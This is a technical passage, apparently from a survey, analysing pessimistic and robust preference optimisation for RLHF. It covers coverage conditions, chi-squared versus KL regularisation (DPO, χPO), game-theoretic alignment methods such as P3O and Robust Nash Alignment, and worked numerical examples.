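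Let ε be the width of P on the data, in the average absolute sense defined earlier. Let π̂ now be the policy that the restricted rule selects. If P contains the true preference function p\*, Gupta and colleagues' lemma states that

p\*(π̂, ν) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε) for every rival ν in R.

The earlier proof for unrestricted rivals needs only a different set of rivals. The definition of R still holds after adding all mixtures of its members, so we can assume that R contains them. The minimax argument then applies within R, and some policy π_R in R is unbeatable among the members of R under p\*. This policy takes the place of π\* in the proof. Let p̃ and ν̃ be the model in P and the rival in R least favourable to π_R. The same five steps then show that the shortfall from 1/2 is at most the disagreement between p̃ and p\* about π_R against ν̃. Both of these policies are in R, so the data limit that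 disagreement. An average is never larger in size than the root of the average square, which gives

|p̃(π_R, ν̃) − p\*(π_R, ν̃)| ≤ √(C × average of (p̃ − p\*)² over pairs from the data policy).

Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so (p̃ − p\*)² is at most |p̃ − p\*|, and its average is at most ε. The shortfall is thus at most √(Cε), half the lemma's bound. Gupta and colleagues get the extra factor of 2 because they work with the square roots of the probabilities.

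Measuring the width by squared error from the start gives a better rate as well. With a class F of candidate models and L = ln(|F|/δ), every member of Ye and colleagues' squared-distance set has an average squared distance from p̂ of at most 8L/n under the data policy, as shown earlier. Two members therefore have an average squared distance of at most 32L/n, and the shortfall is at most

√(32LC/n) = 4√(2LC/n).

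This is the same expression as in the paper's theorem for unrestricted rivals, but C now depends only on the rivals in R, so the developer can keep it small by admitting fewer of them. The bound √(Cε) shrinks more slowly, because the same data guarantee only that ε is at most √(32L/n). It therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for the squared-error bound. For a million candidates, δ = 0.05, C = 4 and a million comparisons, the squared-error bound allows a shortfall of 0.05, √(Cε) allows 0.30, and the lemma as stated allows 0.61, which is too large to rule anything out.

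The printed proof contains two mistakes. One step subtracts the *smallest* distance between p\* and any model in P. That distance is zero because p\* is in P, so the step would imply that the chosen policy never falls short of 1/2, however poor the data. It should subtract the distance from p\* to p̃, the model least favourable to π_R. This is easy to fix because ε bounds the distance from p\* to every model in P.

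The KL penalties cause more trouble. Gupta and colleagues' rule applies them to both policies, but the proof leaves them out, and the lemma can be false when they are present. Suppose y₁ always beats y₂, the developer knows this for certain, and the data policy and the reference policy both give each response half the time. Then ε = 0, and the lemma promises at least 1/2 against every covered rival. But a very strong penalty holds π̂ close to the reference policy, and people prefer always answering y₁ to that policy 75% of the time. With C = 4, always answering y₁ is a covered rival. Keeping the penalties in every line of the proof gives a correct version, in the same form as the earlier certificates:

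p\*(π̂, ν) ≥ 1/2 − √(Cε) + β KL(π̂‖π₀) − β KL(ν‖π₀).

### Why the impossibility results still hold

The lemma gives no guarantee against a rival outside R. In Huang and colleagues' construction with four responses, for example, the data never include d. Any mixture of a, b and c scores exactly 1/2 against every rival that uses only those three, but it may lose to d. The impossibility result includes that possible loss, which falls outside the lemma's scope.

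*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes unilateral coverage as necessary for "any meaningful guarantees" in zero-sum games. This is too strong unless a meaningful guarantee must hold against every rival. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) makes the narrower claim that no algorithm can approximate the unbeatable policy well if the reference policy covers the possible responses poorly. It evaluates the approximation against the strongest rival of any kind.

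The restriction also makes the condition easier to check. Unilateral coverage depends on the equilibrium policy, which is unknown. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls this a circularity problem that makes the condition hard to verify in practice. The limit on probability ratios depends only on the rival and the data policy, and the developer often has both.

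Ye and colleagues prove a result that relaxes the coverage condition without restricting the rivals. In the bound for the unrestricted rule, they replace the worst rival ν̃ with any other rival ν. The bound then contains the uncertainty about the unbeatable policy against ν, plus the amount by which that policy's worst-case preference is higher against ν than against ν̃. The replacement helps if some well-covered rival is almost as damaging as ν̃, but it does not help in the three-response example. Suppose always answering y₁ is in fact unbeatable. Its worst-case preference is 0 against y₃ and 1/2 against a copy of itself, so replacing y₃ with y₁ adds 1/2 to the bound, which then allows any loss.

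A rival that only sometimes gives responses the data do not cover weakens the guarantee less. Suppose it gives such responses with probability q and otherwise behaves like a member of R. At worst, the chosen policy loses every comparison with the uncovered responses, so its true preference over this rival is at least (1 − q)(1/2 − √(Cε)), leaving out the KL penalties. With q = 0.1 and √(Cε) = 0.05, the guarantee is about 0.41. A much stronger model that rarely writes anything like the data would have a q close to 1, so the guarantee against it would be close to zero.

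### A test with three responses

Gupta and colleagues tested the restriction on problems small enough to solve by brute force. Each problem has three responses and a known true preference function, p\*. They varied how often the data policy gives y₃, from 0% to 20% of the time, and divided the rest equally between y₁ and y₂. For each setting they drew 500 pairs of responses, sampled a label for each pair from p\*, and fitted p̂. If the data policy gives y₃ 1% of the time, only about ten of the 500 pairs compare it with another response.

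Their plausible set contains every preference function whose value on each pair is within c standard deviations of the estimate. They searched over 11 values for each policy probability and 11 values for each of the three unknown preferences, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They compared three policies:

- the plug-in policy, which is unbeatable under p̂
- a pessimistic policy whose rival pays a KL penalty for departing from a uniform reference policy
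- a restricted version, in which a tenth of the rival's penalty is for departing from the data policy instead.

The restriction rules out y₃ completely only if the data never include it, because the rival's penalty for using y₃ is then infinite. If the data policy gives y₃ 1% of the time, the combined penalty pulls the rival towards a policy that still gives y₃ 25% of the time, compared with 33% without the restriction.

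The restricted version did consistently well, especially when y₃ was very rare in the data and had little weight in the true unbeatable policy. Gupta and colleagues explain that it avoids relying too heavily on a poorly tested response. They note that when y₃ deserves a large weight, even a few comparisons may be enough for the plug-in policy to use it correctly and perform well. Since a developer does not know which case applies, Gupta and colleagues recommend the restricted version as a safe default.

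Two features of the test favour the pessimistic versions. First, Gupta and colleagues set c to the smallest value for which the plausible set contains p\*. A real developer couldn't do this, because they wouldn't know p\*. Second, they score each policy by its lowest true preference against responses that the data policy gives at least 5% of the time. If y₃ is rarer than that, a policy's score doesn't fall when people prefer y₃ to the policy.

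The test also never includes a case where y₃, the rare response, is clearly better than the other two, which is when ignoring it would do the most harm. The test uses nine true preference functions, and the weight of y₃ in the unbeatable policy ranges from 0 to 1 across them. In all nine, however, the average preference for y₃ over y₁ and y₂ is exactly 1/2. Where its weight is 1, y₃ only ties with both of the others, and since y₁ always beats y₂, always answering y₁ is unbeatable too.

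A calculation with their main example shows how much the scoring matters. In that example, people prefer y₁ to y₂ 55% of the time, y₂ to y₃ 72.5% of the time and y₃ to y₁ 72.5% of the time. Suppose the data never include y₃ but determine the preference between y₁ and y₂ exactly, and leave out the KL penalties. The results are:

| Rivals allowed | Policy chosen | Lowest true preference against y₁ and y₂ | Lowest true preference against all three |
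|---|---|---|---|
| Only y₁ and y₂ | always y₁ | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Any | y₁ and y₃, half the time each | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The restricted rule does better if the only rivals are y₁ and y₂, and worse if y₃ is also a rival. A developer who only needs to improve on models similar to the one that generated the responses in the data has good reason to restrict the rivals. But if the developer expects users to compare the chatbot with very different systems, the data would need to include comparisons with those systems' responses.

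## Can regularisation replace an explicit set of models?

Searching a set of preference models for the least favourable one is hard when the policy is a language model. Penalising the policy for moving away from the reference policy takes much less computation, since it needs only one fitted model and the policy's own probabilities. Theorists make two different claims for such penalties: that a suitable penalty is itself a form of pessimism, and that a game with KL penalties needs no pessimism.

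### A penalty that acts like a plausible set

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rests on an identity. Write z(y) for the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). If π is the best policy for a reward r under a KL penalty of strength β, then r(y) equals β log z(y) plus a constant. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley-Terry likelihood and fits π directly. Huang and colleagues change one function in it. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation or χPO, maximises

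Σ log σ(β[φ(z(winner)) − φ(z(loser))]), where φ(z) = z + log z and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

DPO has φ(z) = log z. The extra z adds β times the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty:

D(π) = ½ Σ π₀(y) (z(y) − 1)².

The logarithm has to stay because a chi-squared penalty alone can set a response's probability to exactly zero, where the identity fails.

The chi-squared divergence limits how far errors in the fitted reward carry over to a new policy. Suppose π₀ also supplied the compared responses, and let ε be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward on responses from π₀. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on responses from π is at most

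ε √(1 + 2D(π)).

KL gives no such bound. Suppose the fitted reward is wrong by 1 on a single response, which π₀ gives once in a million times, so that ε is 0.001. A policy that gives this response 10% of the time has a KL of 1.06 and an average error of 0.1. If π₀ instead gives the response once in a trillion times, ε is a thousand times smaller, but a policy with the same KL can still give it 4.5% of the time, for an average error of 0.045. The chi-squared divergence is much larger for the second policy, with 1 + 2D rising from 10,000 to about two billion.

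The same inequality connects the penalty to a plausible set. Take all rewards within a root-mean-square distance ε of the fitted reward r̂ on responses from π₀. The lowest advantage of π over π₀ under any of them is

(advantage under r̂) − ε √(2D(π)).

For any β, ε√(2D) is at most βD + ε²/(2β). Maximising the advantage under r̂ minus βD therefore maximises a lower bound on this worst case, up to the constant ε²/(2β), so the first claim is correct in this setting.

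A performance guarantee follows. The chosen policy's penalised score is at least that of any target policy. If D is the target's divergence, the chosen policy's true average reward is below the target's by at most

ε √(2D) + βD + ε²/(2β).

Huang and colleagues prove a bound of this form for χPO, with different constants. They call the second term bias, because a strong penalty holds the policy back even when r̂ is right. The third is the overoptimisation error, which grows when the penalty is too weak. Setting β = ε/√(2D) balances the two and gives a total of 2ε√(2D). The only divergence in the bound is the target's, so single-policy coverage is enough. The error shrinks as 1/√n for n comparisons, but its constant grows exponentially with the range of the scores. Huang and colleagues regard this growth as unavoidable under the Bradley-Terry model.

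An example from Huang and colleagues shows what the extra z does. The reference policy gives response A half the time, B and C once in 2,000 times each, and D otherwise. A scores 1/2 and D scores 0. Either B scores 1 and C scores 0, or the reverse. With 1,000 comparisons, about 14% of datasets contain neither B nor C, and the two possible rewards then fit the data equally well. Suppose B is the good response but the fit favours C. At β = 0.05, DPO gives C 96% of the time and χPO gives it 0.5% of the time. A larger β helps DPO, but even with the best β its average reward is about 0.03 below that of always answering A, compared with 0.003 for χPO. They also construct a harder case in which DPO does poorly for every β. The explicit worst-case rule would keep both rewards and earn at least 1/2 under either, because always answering A earns 1/2 under both.

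### When the chi-squared penalty misjudges uncertainty

All of this requires the reference policy to be the data policy. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) considers developers who reuse comparisons of other models' responses. In its example, the reference policy gives three responses equally often, while the data cover a good response well and a poor one hardly at all. The one label on the poor response may favour it by chance. The penalty treats both responses alike because the reference policy gives them equally often. The paper proves that χPO with β up to 1/3 then has at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. More comparisons do not remove the problem if the poor response stays this rare in the data, and DPO fails in the same way.

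*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* avoids this dependence. It proves a single-policy guarantee for every β, and one with a faster rate when β is large. But the faster bound requires a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model.

Even when π₀ did supply the data, the chi-squared penalty does not use any structure in preferences. The corresponding set contains every reward close to r̂ on average, including those that no candidate model could represent. Since 1 + 2D is at least exp(KL), the bound soon becomes useless for long responses. With ε = 0.01, keeping the average error to at most 0.1 requires 1 + 2D to be at most 100, which limits the KL of a whole response to 4.6. An explicit set of rewards based on accuracy and politeness could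 allow a much larger change in wording. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier methods have guarantees that use such structure, and that their own technique does not seem able to provide one.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also finds KL strictly worse than chi-squared in the worst case, but notes that the difference is small when all candidate policies stay close to the reference. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, χPO clearly outperformed DPO only with longer training or a weaker penalty.

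### Circular preferences

For general preferences, Huang and colleagues use an iterative version of χPO. It fits one preference function p̂ by least squares and then trains the policy against itself. In each round, the reward for a response is its fitted preference over a response from the current policy. A regression on unlabelled pairs of responses produces the next policy, with separate penalties for moving away from the reference policy and from the previous round's policy. The output is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

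Their theorem bounds the duality gap of this mixture. Leaving out logarithms and other constants, the bound for n labelled and m unlabelled pairs is

(advantage lost by limiting rivals to divergence C) + C (1/√n + 1/√m),

for whichever C makes the sum smallest. The first term compares the strongest rival to the learned policy with the strongest rival whose chi-squared divergence from the reference is at most C. The data therefore do not have to cover every rival, as unilateral coverage requires. They have to cover one that does almost as well as the strongest. A developer cannot check this in advance, because it depends on the policy that training produces.

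The theorem does not contradict the impossibility result for single-policy coverage, because in the four-response construction described earlier the strongest rival may give the uncovered response d, which keeps the first term large for every C. When all policies have a divergence of at most C, the bound shrinks as C/√n, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of C²/ε² comparisons, although the paper states C/ε². The explicit set has a better bound, proportional to √(C/n) for its own coverage coefficient C, but iterative χPO has the advantage that every step is an ordinary regression.

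### Why a KL-regularised game can tolerate a plug-in policy

Zhang and colleagues support the second claim with a method that has no uncertainty term. They fit p̂ by least squares and compute the policy that is unbeatable under p̂ when both players pay a KL penalty. If the data have unilateral coverage with constant C, the duality gap in the penalised game is at most a constant times

(1/β + 1/β³) C ln(|F|/δ)/n.

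Ye and colleagues' bound for the explicit set shrinks only as 1/√n.

The faster rate comes from the KL penalty. The best response to a rival ν is a softmax policy, which gives each y a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(p(y, ν)/β). Playing another policy π instead lowers the penalised objective by exactly β times the KL divergence of π from that best response. If the exponents of two softmax policies differ by at most x, the KL divergence between them is at most x²/2. The loss from an error in p̂ is therefore at most proportional to the square of the error, and the average squared error of a least-squares fit shrinks as 1/n.

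It remains to show that errors about the learned policy π̂ do no damage. Let π\* be the unbeatable policy in the true penalised game. For a single prompt, the two softmax formulas and the symmetry of preferences give

β [KL(π̂‖π\*) + KL(π\*‖π̂)] = p\*(π\*, π̂) − p̂(π\*, π̂).

Errors about π̂ against itself cancel, because every preference function gives p(π̂, π̂) = 1/2. The distance between the two policies thus depends only on errors about comparisons with π\*, and unilateral coverage limits those. If p̂ is wrong by at most E on π\* against any response, the true penalised preference for π̂ over any rival is at least

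1/2 − (1 + 1/β)² E²/(2β).

With E = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.0002 at β = 1 and 0.06 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the formula gives a bound of about 51, which is too large to guarantee anything.

Zhang and colleagues believe theirs is the first pessimism-free guarantee for these games, but *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) had already reported the same rate for general preferences. Its proof uses the fact that, with preferences between 0 and 1, an optimal penalised policy gives any response at most exp(1/β) times as often as the reference does. This provides some coverage automatically, but the bound contains the factor exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

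Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, extend the 1/n rate to games with several steps. They describe KL as implicit pessimism because a response that the reference policy almost never gives will stay rare, however high its estimated value. This is true only when β is large enough. In the DPO example, the frequency of one response rose from 1 in 2,000 to 96%.

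*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* drops the assumption that one player's gain is the other's loss. Instead of unilateral coverage, it requires the data to cover each player's alternatives while the others follow the known reference policy, a condition the developer can check more easily. The rate is still 1/n for a Nash equilibrium, in which players act independently, but the bound contains a factor of exp(m/β) for m players. With two players and β = 0.1, this factor is about 485 million. Computing a Nash equilibrium is also intractable in general. For a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is easier to compute and lets players coordinate, the rate returns to the slower 1/√n because the errors no longer cancel.

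### What pessimism adds when there is a single reward

A pessimistic learner can also achieve the 1/n rate. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove this for a learner with a reward function and a KL penalty. They show that the loss from using an estimated reward is at most 1/β times the estimate's average squared error under some policy between the learned one and the best one. A plug-in method does not control which policy that is, so earlier proofs required the data to cover every such policy.

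Zhao and colleagues instead subtract an uncertainty term from their estimate so that it is never too high. Moving from the best policy towards the learned one then takes probability away from the responses that the estimate underrates most. The average squared error is therefore largest under the best policy, so the data only need to cover that policy. They also prove that the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to the best policy's coverage coefficient. Their extension to comparisons assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, so it does not apply to cyclic preferences.

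Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out when the fast rate applies. Let K be the number of prompts times the number of responses times the coverage coefficient of the best policy. Up to logarithms and constants, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is

- K/(βn) if β is at least √(K/n)
- √(K/n) if β is smaller.

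A pessimistic method attains both. With K = 10,000 and a million observations, β must be about 0.1 or more to get the fast rate. Below that, the penalty no longer improves the rate.

With a chi-squared penalty, Zhao and colleagues reach an error of order 1/(βn) without pessimism or any coverage condition. In their simulations, poorer coverage left a lasting gap under KL but almost none under chi-squared once the sample was large. However, they measure success by reward minus the penalty. Their error term corresponds to ε²/(2β) in the bound for χPO. When success is measured by reward alone, coverage still matters through the bias term βD.

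### Which guarantee is stronger?

For general preferences, whether regularisation can replace an explicit set of models depends mainly on β. The table compares the bound above for the plug-in policy with Ye and colleagues' bound for the explicit set, both in the penalised game. Both bounds are calculated for one prompt, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and a coverage coefficient of 1.

| β | Comparisons after which the plug-in bound is lower | Shortfall allowed by both bounds at that point |
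|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 130 | 2.0 (no guarantee yet) |
| 0.1 | 12 million | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 9 trillion | 0.000008 |

At β = 1 the plug-in bound is lower at any useful sample size, but a penalty that strong prevents any response from becoming more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy. Nan and colleagues used β = 0.0025 in the training runs described earlier, and at that strength the explicit set has a far better guarantee. The factor 1/β³ may overstate the plug-in policy's real losses, because these bounds are upper limits and none of these papers proves that the factor is necessary.

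The explicit set also has the better guarantee if the developer cares about what people prefer rather than the penalised score. Against a rival with a KL of k from the reference policy, the penalised score can understate the loss by up to βk. A smaller β reduces this gap but increases the statistical error, which scales as 1/(β³n). The best β gives a total error of order 1/n^(1/4). The explicit set doesn't need KL penalties, and without them its error shrinks as 1/√n. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, χPO also achieves 1/√n for the unpenalised reward, so it is a good substitute for the set if the data came from the reference policy and the target policy stays close to that policy.

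Neither KL result covers a response that people never compared. Zhang and colleagues allow only responses that the reference policy can give, and unilateral coverage then requires data comparing each of them with π\*. Suppose the reference policy gives y₁ and y₃ half the time each, but the comparisons came from another model that never gives y₃. If p̂ predicts that y₃ always beats y₁, the plug-in policy at β = 0.1 gives y₃ 99.3% of the time. If the truth is the reverse, people prefer y₁ to the policy's answers 99.7% of the time. With the same penalties, the explicit worst-case rule splits its answers evenly between y₁ and y₃, as in the earlier three-response example, so people prefer y₁ to its answers at most 75% of the time.

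## How can the worst case be computed for a language model?

The explicit worst-case rule protects users only if the developer can compute it. With three responses, a program can try every combination of policy, rival and preference function on a grid. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, and its preference model may have billions of weights. Practical methods therefore replace the search with an objective that ordinary gradient training can optimize, but most of them lose part of the guarantee.

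### Why self-play no longer works

When the preference model p is known, one player's win is the other's loss and both players face the same problem. The same policy solves it for both, so a developer can train one policy against copies of itself. This symmetry breaks when an adversary chooses both the rival and p, because it always chooses p to favour the rival. The strongest rival is then usually a different policy. Comparing a policy with a copy of itself would not show its worst case, because p(π, π) is 1/2 under every p.

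The developer has to search for the rival and the model together. Either search is easy on its own. For a fixed p, a formula gives the best KL-penalised rival. For two fixed policies and a convex plausible set P, finding the worst p is a convex problem, since p(π, ν) is linear in p. But a search that alternates between the two can stop too early. Take the earlier example in which y₁ always beats y₂ and nothing is known about y₃, and let π give y₁ 70% of the time and y₃ 30%:

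| p(y₁, y₃) | Preference for π over y₁ | Preference for π over y₃ | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The true worst case is 0.15. A search that starts at p(y₁, y₃) = 0.6 identifies y₁ as the stronger rival, strengthens it by raising p(y₁, y₃) to 1, and stops there. It returns a worst case of 0.35, more than twice the true value.

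Ahmed and colleagues describe the same difficulty in general terms. Substituting the formula for the best rival leaves, apart from the policy's own penalty,

−β log Σ π₀(y) exp(−p(π, y)/β),

which is a concave function of p. A concave function takes its minimum at an extreme point of the set, and there can be very many of these. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so if each pair has its own independent range, the set has 2⁴⁵ corners, or about 35 trillion. Minimising a concave function over a convex set is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

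This argument shows that the problem belongs to a class that is hard in general, but it doesn't prove that this particular problem is hard. If the rival has no KL penalty, its best policy always gives the same response. If P is also convex and the list of possible responses is short, the developer can solve one convex problem per response and take the lowest value. For a language model, the main obstacle is that nobody can list all the possible responses.

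### P3O: a moving average as the rival

Gupta and colleagues turn their restricted rule into a training method called Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization, or P3O. They start by replacing the hard limit on rivals with a penalty. Writing π_D for the data policy, they seek the policy that attains

max over π of min over p in P and ν of p(π, ν) − β KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − α)β KL(ν‖π₀) + αβ KL(ν‖π_D).

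A positive α penalizes the rival for giving responses that are rare in the data. Four more steps lead to something a developer can train.

**Eliminating the rival.** Let m be the policy proportional to π₀^(1−α) π_D^α. The best rival gives each response y with a probability proportional to m(y) exp(−p(π, y)/β). Substituting it leaves the term

−β log E[exp(−p(π, y)/β)], with y drawn from m,

which acts as a soft minimum over the rival's responses. Suppose m gives two responses equally often, and π has a preference of 0.6 over one and 0.4 over the other. At β = 1 the term is 0.495, close to the average of 0.5. At β = 0.01 it is 0.407, close to the minimum of 0.4. (The lemma in the paper omits the β in front of the logarithm, but its proof includes it.)

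**Removing the logarithm.** A small batch of sampled responses gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation, but not of its logarithm, so the gradients would be biased. Gupta and colleagues therefore use an inequality from variational inference. For any policy ν̄, the soft minimum is at most

p(π, ν̄) + β KL(ν̄‖m).

This is because the lowest value over all rivals cannot exceed the value for a particular rival ν̄. The two are equal only if ν̄ is the best rival.

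P3O uses a rival policy proportional to π̄^(1−α) π_D^α, where π̄ is a moving average of the policy's own past versions and π_D is the data policy. Gupta and colleagues choose this rival because the one that would make the bound exact resembles the updates in earlier self-play algorithms.

**Replacing the set.** A penalty for departing from p̂ takes the place of the limit on p. With ν̄ for the combined rival, the final objective is

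p(π, ν̄) − β KL(π‖π₀) + λ KL_D(p̂‖p),

where the last term averages the divergence between the two models' predictions over pairs from the data policy. Training adjusts π to raise this objective and p to lower it. The paper prints a minus sign before λ, which would reward p for moving away from the data, so the sign has to be a plus.

The penalty makes well-tested preferences harder to change. Suppose p̂ puts A's preference over B at 0.6, and each pair has its own free parameter. How far the adversary lowers this preference depends on λ times the pair's share of the data, divided by the pair's weight in the contest between π and ν̄. The adversary lowers it to 0.58 if this ratio is 10, to 0.37 if the ratio is 1, and to zero if the pair never occurs in the data. But a fixed λ does not correspond to a fixed radius, because how far p can move depends on the current policy. The developer therefore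 cannot say which plausible set the final policy is robust to.

Because of the second step, P3O maximises an upper bound on the intended worst case. A high value might mean that π does well against every rival, or only that ν̄ is weak. The training objective therefore does not give a lower bound on the worst case, and the guarantee that the restricted rule is nearly unbeaten by covered rivals does not extend to P3O.

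The moving average also limits how long the pessimism lasts. If training converges, π̄ approaches π. At α = 0 the rival is then a copy of π, so the first term is 1/2 for every p and only the penalty still acts on the preference model. The penalty pulls p back to p̂ on every pair that the data policy produces, while on other pairs p stays wherever training left it. If the data policy produces all pairs, π can converge only to the plug-in solution. So at α = 0 P3O is pessimistic mainly while the policy is changing, when it marks down responses that π now gives more often than its past versions did.

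A positive α would keep the rival tied to the data policy and so keep up the pressure on p. Gupta and colleagues set α to zero for language models because their reference and data policies were similar, which they say leaves α with no influence. This is true of the original objective, where α only divides the rival's penalty between those two policies. But in the final objective, α mixes the data policy with the moving average, so it still has an effect.

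PRPO, the reward-based form of P3O, replaces p with a Bradley-Terry model and lets the adversary adjust a reward function r. The adversary can no longer treat each pair separately, because lowering the score of y₃ makes it look worse against every response. Replacing the preference probability with its log-odds turns the first term into the average reward of π minus that of the rival. Gupta and colleagues note that earlier pessimistic methods for rewards have this form, often with a fixed rival.

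### Four players and a valid lower bound

Ahmed and colleagues' method, Robust Nash Alignment, approximates the worst case from below. Their plausible set is the KL ball described earlier, with budget ρ around a nominal estimate p°. They add a price γ for each unit of divergence beyond the budget, which gives a game with four players:

F(π, γ, ν, p) = J(π, ν; p) + γ [KL(p‖p°) − ρ],

where J is the preference for π over ν with KL penalties of strength β on both policies. The policy π and the price γ are chosen to raise F, and the rival ν and the preference function p to lower it.

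For a given π, the exact worst case comes from choosing the rival first, then the Lagrange multiplier, then the preference function. The proxy fixes the multiplier before the rival. Because the multiplier then can't depend on the rival, the proxy never exceeds the exact worst case. For technical reasons, the method also keeps every preference between δ and 1 − δ, which changes the worst case by at most δ. Subtracting δ and any remaining optimisation error from the proxy's value gives a valid lower bound on the worst case, which P3O's objective doesn't provide.

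The proxy is easier to solve because F is jointly convex in ν and p when the penalty weight γ is large enough. The product of ν and p is not convex, but the two KL terms add enough curvature to offset it if βγ is at least 1/4. Ahmed and colleagues therefore allow only values of γ above some γ_min ≥ 1/(4β). This lower limit can penalize the adversary's moves too heavily, and the proxy may then fall below the exact value by up to ργ_min.

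Since γ_min is at least 1/(4β), this possible gap is at least ρ/(4β). At β = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap can be as small as 0.025. At β = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, which Ahmed and colleagues use in their small games, it is at least 1, so the bound allows any loss. Keeping the gap to 0.05 at β = 0.05 requires a ρ of at most 0.01, and the adversary can then lower a preference of 0.6 only to about 0.53.

Ahmed and colleagues state that the gap disappears if the ideal Lagrange multiplier lies in the permitted range for every policy and every rival. This condition cannot hold as stated, because when the rival is a copy of π, the preference function has no effect on J, so the ideal multiplier is zero, which the permitted range excludes. A weaker condition that covers only the strongest rivals might be enough, but the paper doesn't prove this.

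The algorithm updates all four players at once. Each step uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which dampens the oscillation common in such games. If δ shrinks as 1/√T, the worst case of the average policy over T steps is within ργ_min plus a term of order 1/√T of the best possible. The constants contain the factor exp(1/β), so they are very large when the penalty is weak. For three equally likely reference responses and β = 0.05, the bound guarantees an optimisation error of 0.01 only after more than 100 billion steps, though actual training may need far fewer.

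Each step also needs the preference between every pair of responses, so the theorem covers only finite lists. For language models, Ahmed and colleagues train the policy and the rival as separate adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the same base model. In each step they sample one response from each policy and update both from that comparison. They use a small network with seven inputs to shift the nominal log-odds, rather than choosing p freely, and apply the budget to the average divergence over sampled pairs. They acknowledge that this version has no guarantee.

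The rival starts as a copy of the policy, so at first the preference function doesn't affect the expected outcome, and the process resembles ordinary training. The small network might also miss the most damaging change to p.

### Solving for the worst reward in closed form

Scores make the problem easier if the developer also fixes the baseline μ. The worst case is then taken only over the reward function r. The average reward of π minus that of μ is linear in r for a fixed π and linear in π for a fixed r. If the candidate rewards form a convex class, a minimax theorem therefore lets the developer choose the worst reward first and the policy second.

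Let π_r be the best policy for r under a KL penalty of strength β. By the identity behind DPO, r(y) equals β log(π_r(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant. The penalised advantage of π_r over the baseline is therefore

−β × (average of log(π_r(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y from μ).

The constant cancels because the advantage is a difference of two averages. The least favourable reward is the one whose best policy is most likely to give the baseline's responses.

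Liu and colleagues combine this with their price for fitting the data badly. Instead of searching over rewards, the developer minimises a single loss over policies:

(DPO loss) + ηβ × (average of −log π(y) over responses y from μ),

where η is the weight on the reward advantage, as before. The second term is the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. Some developers already added it to DPO, and this derivation gives a reason for doing so. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization, or RPO.

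Their smallest example has three responses, with true rewards of 1 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for c. The reference policy gives a and b 45% of the time each, and the data consist of one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is then log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β), which reaches its minimum whenever π(b) is zero and π(a) is not. A policy that gives a half the time and c the other half therefore has the same loss as one that always gives a. Adding the imitation term −log π(a) to the loss makes always giving a the only solution. Changing β would not help, because it only rescales the gradient from each comparison, whereas the imitation term changes the gradient's direction.

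The computation no longer uses the plausible set, but the earlier theorem for Liu and colleagues' rule still applies if the class of rewards is convex and training finds the exact minimum. Neither condition holds for neural networks in general. The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, which would keep the probability of b above zero.

The KL penalty is needed when the developer chooses the reward first. In the earlier example with two plausible models, the policy with the best worst case gives B about 76% of the time and C otherwise. Both responses score 0.64 under the worst mixture of those models, so without a penalty, always giving C is also optimal for that mixture, even though its worst case is only 0.30. With a KL penalty, each reward has exactly one best policy, and the best policy for the worst reward is also the policy with the best worst case.

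Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, also avoid a separate search for the adversarial reward, and add a version for online data collection. Their error bound requires the data to cover all policies, as *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* points out. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, take a family of reward models as the set of plausible rewards and also solve the inner minimisation in closed form. The resulting lower bound holds only if the family contains the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

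*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the pessimism into the reward model. Its method, PET, fine-tunes an already fitted reward model so that policies cannot exploit its overestimates, while a loss on the comparisons limits how far the model departs from the data. The developer can then train a policy on the new reward model without an adversary, and the paper proposes omitting the KL penalty too. But without a penalty, if several responses have the same worst-case reward, the reward does not determine how often the policy should give each, as with B and C above. Establishing a floor for the final policy would require a separate check.

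A simpler method gives each response its own range of possible rewards. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, allow the reward of y to differ from its estimate by at most κ(y). The worst-case reward is then the estimate minus κ(y) for every policy, and the best policy is the DPO policy with each probability multiplied by exp(−κ(y)/β) and rescaled. The developer can apply this adjustment to a finished model without retraining. At β = 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.2 cuts a response's relative weight to about 14% of its original value.

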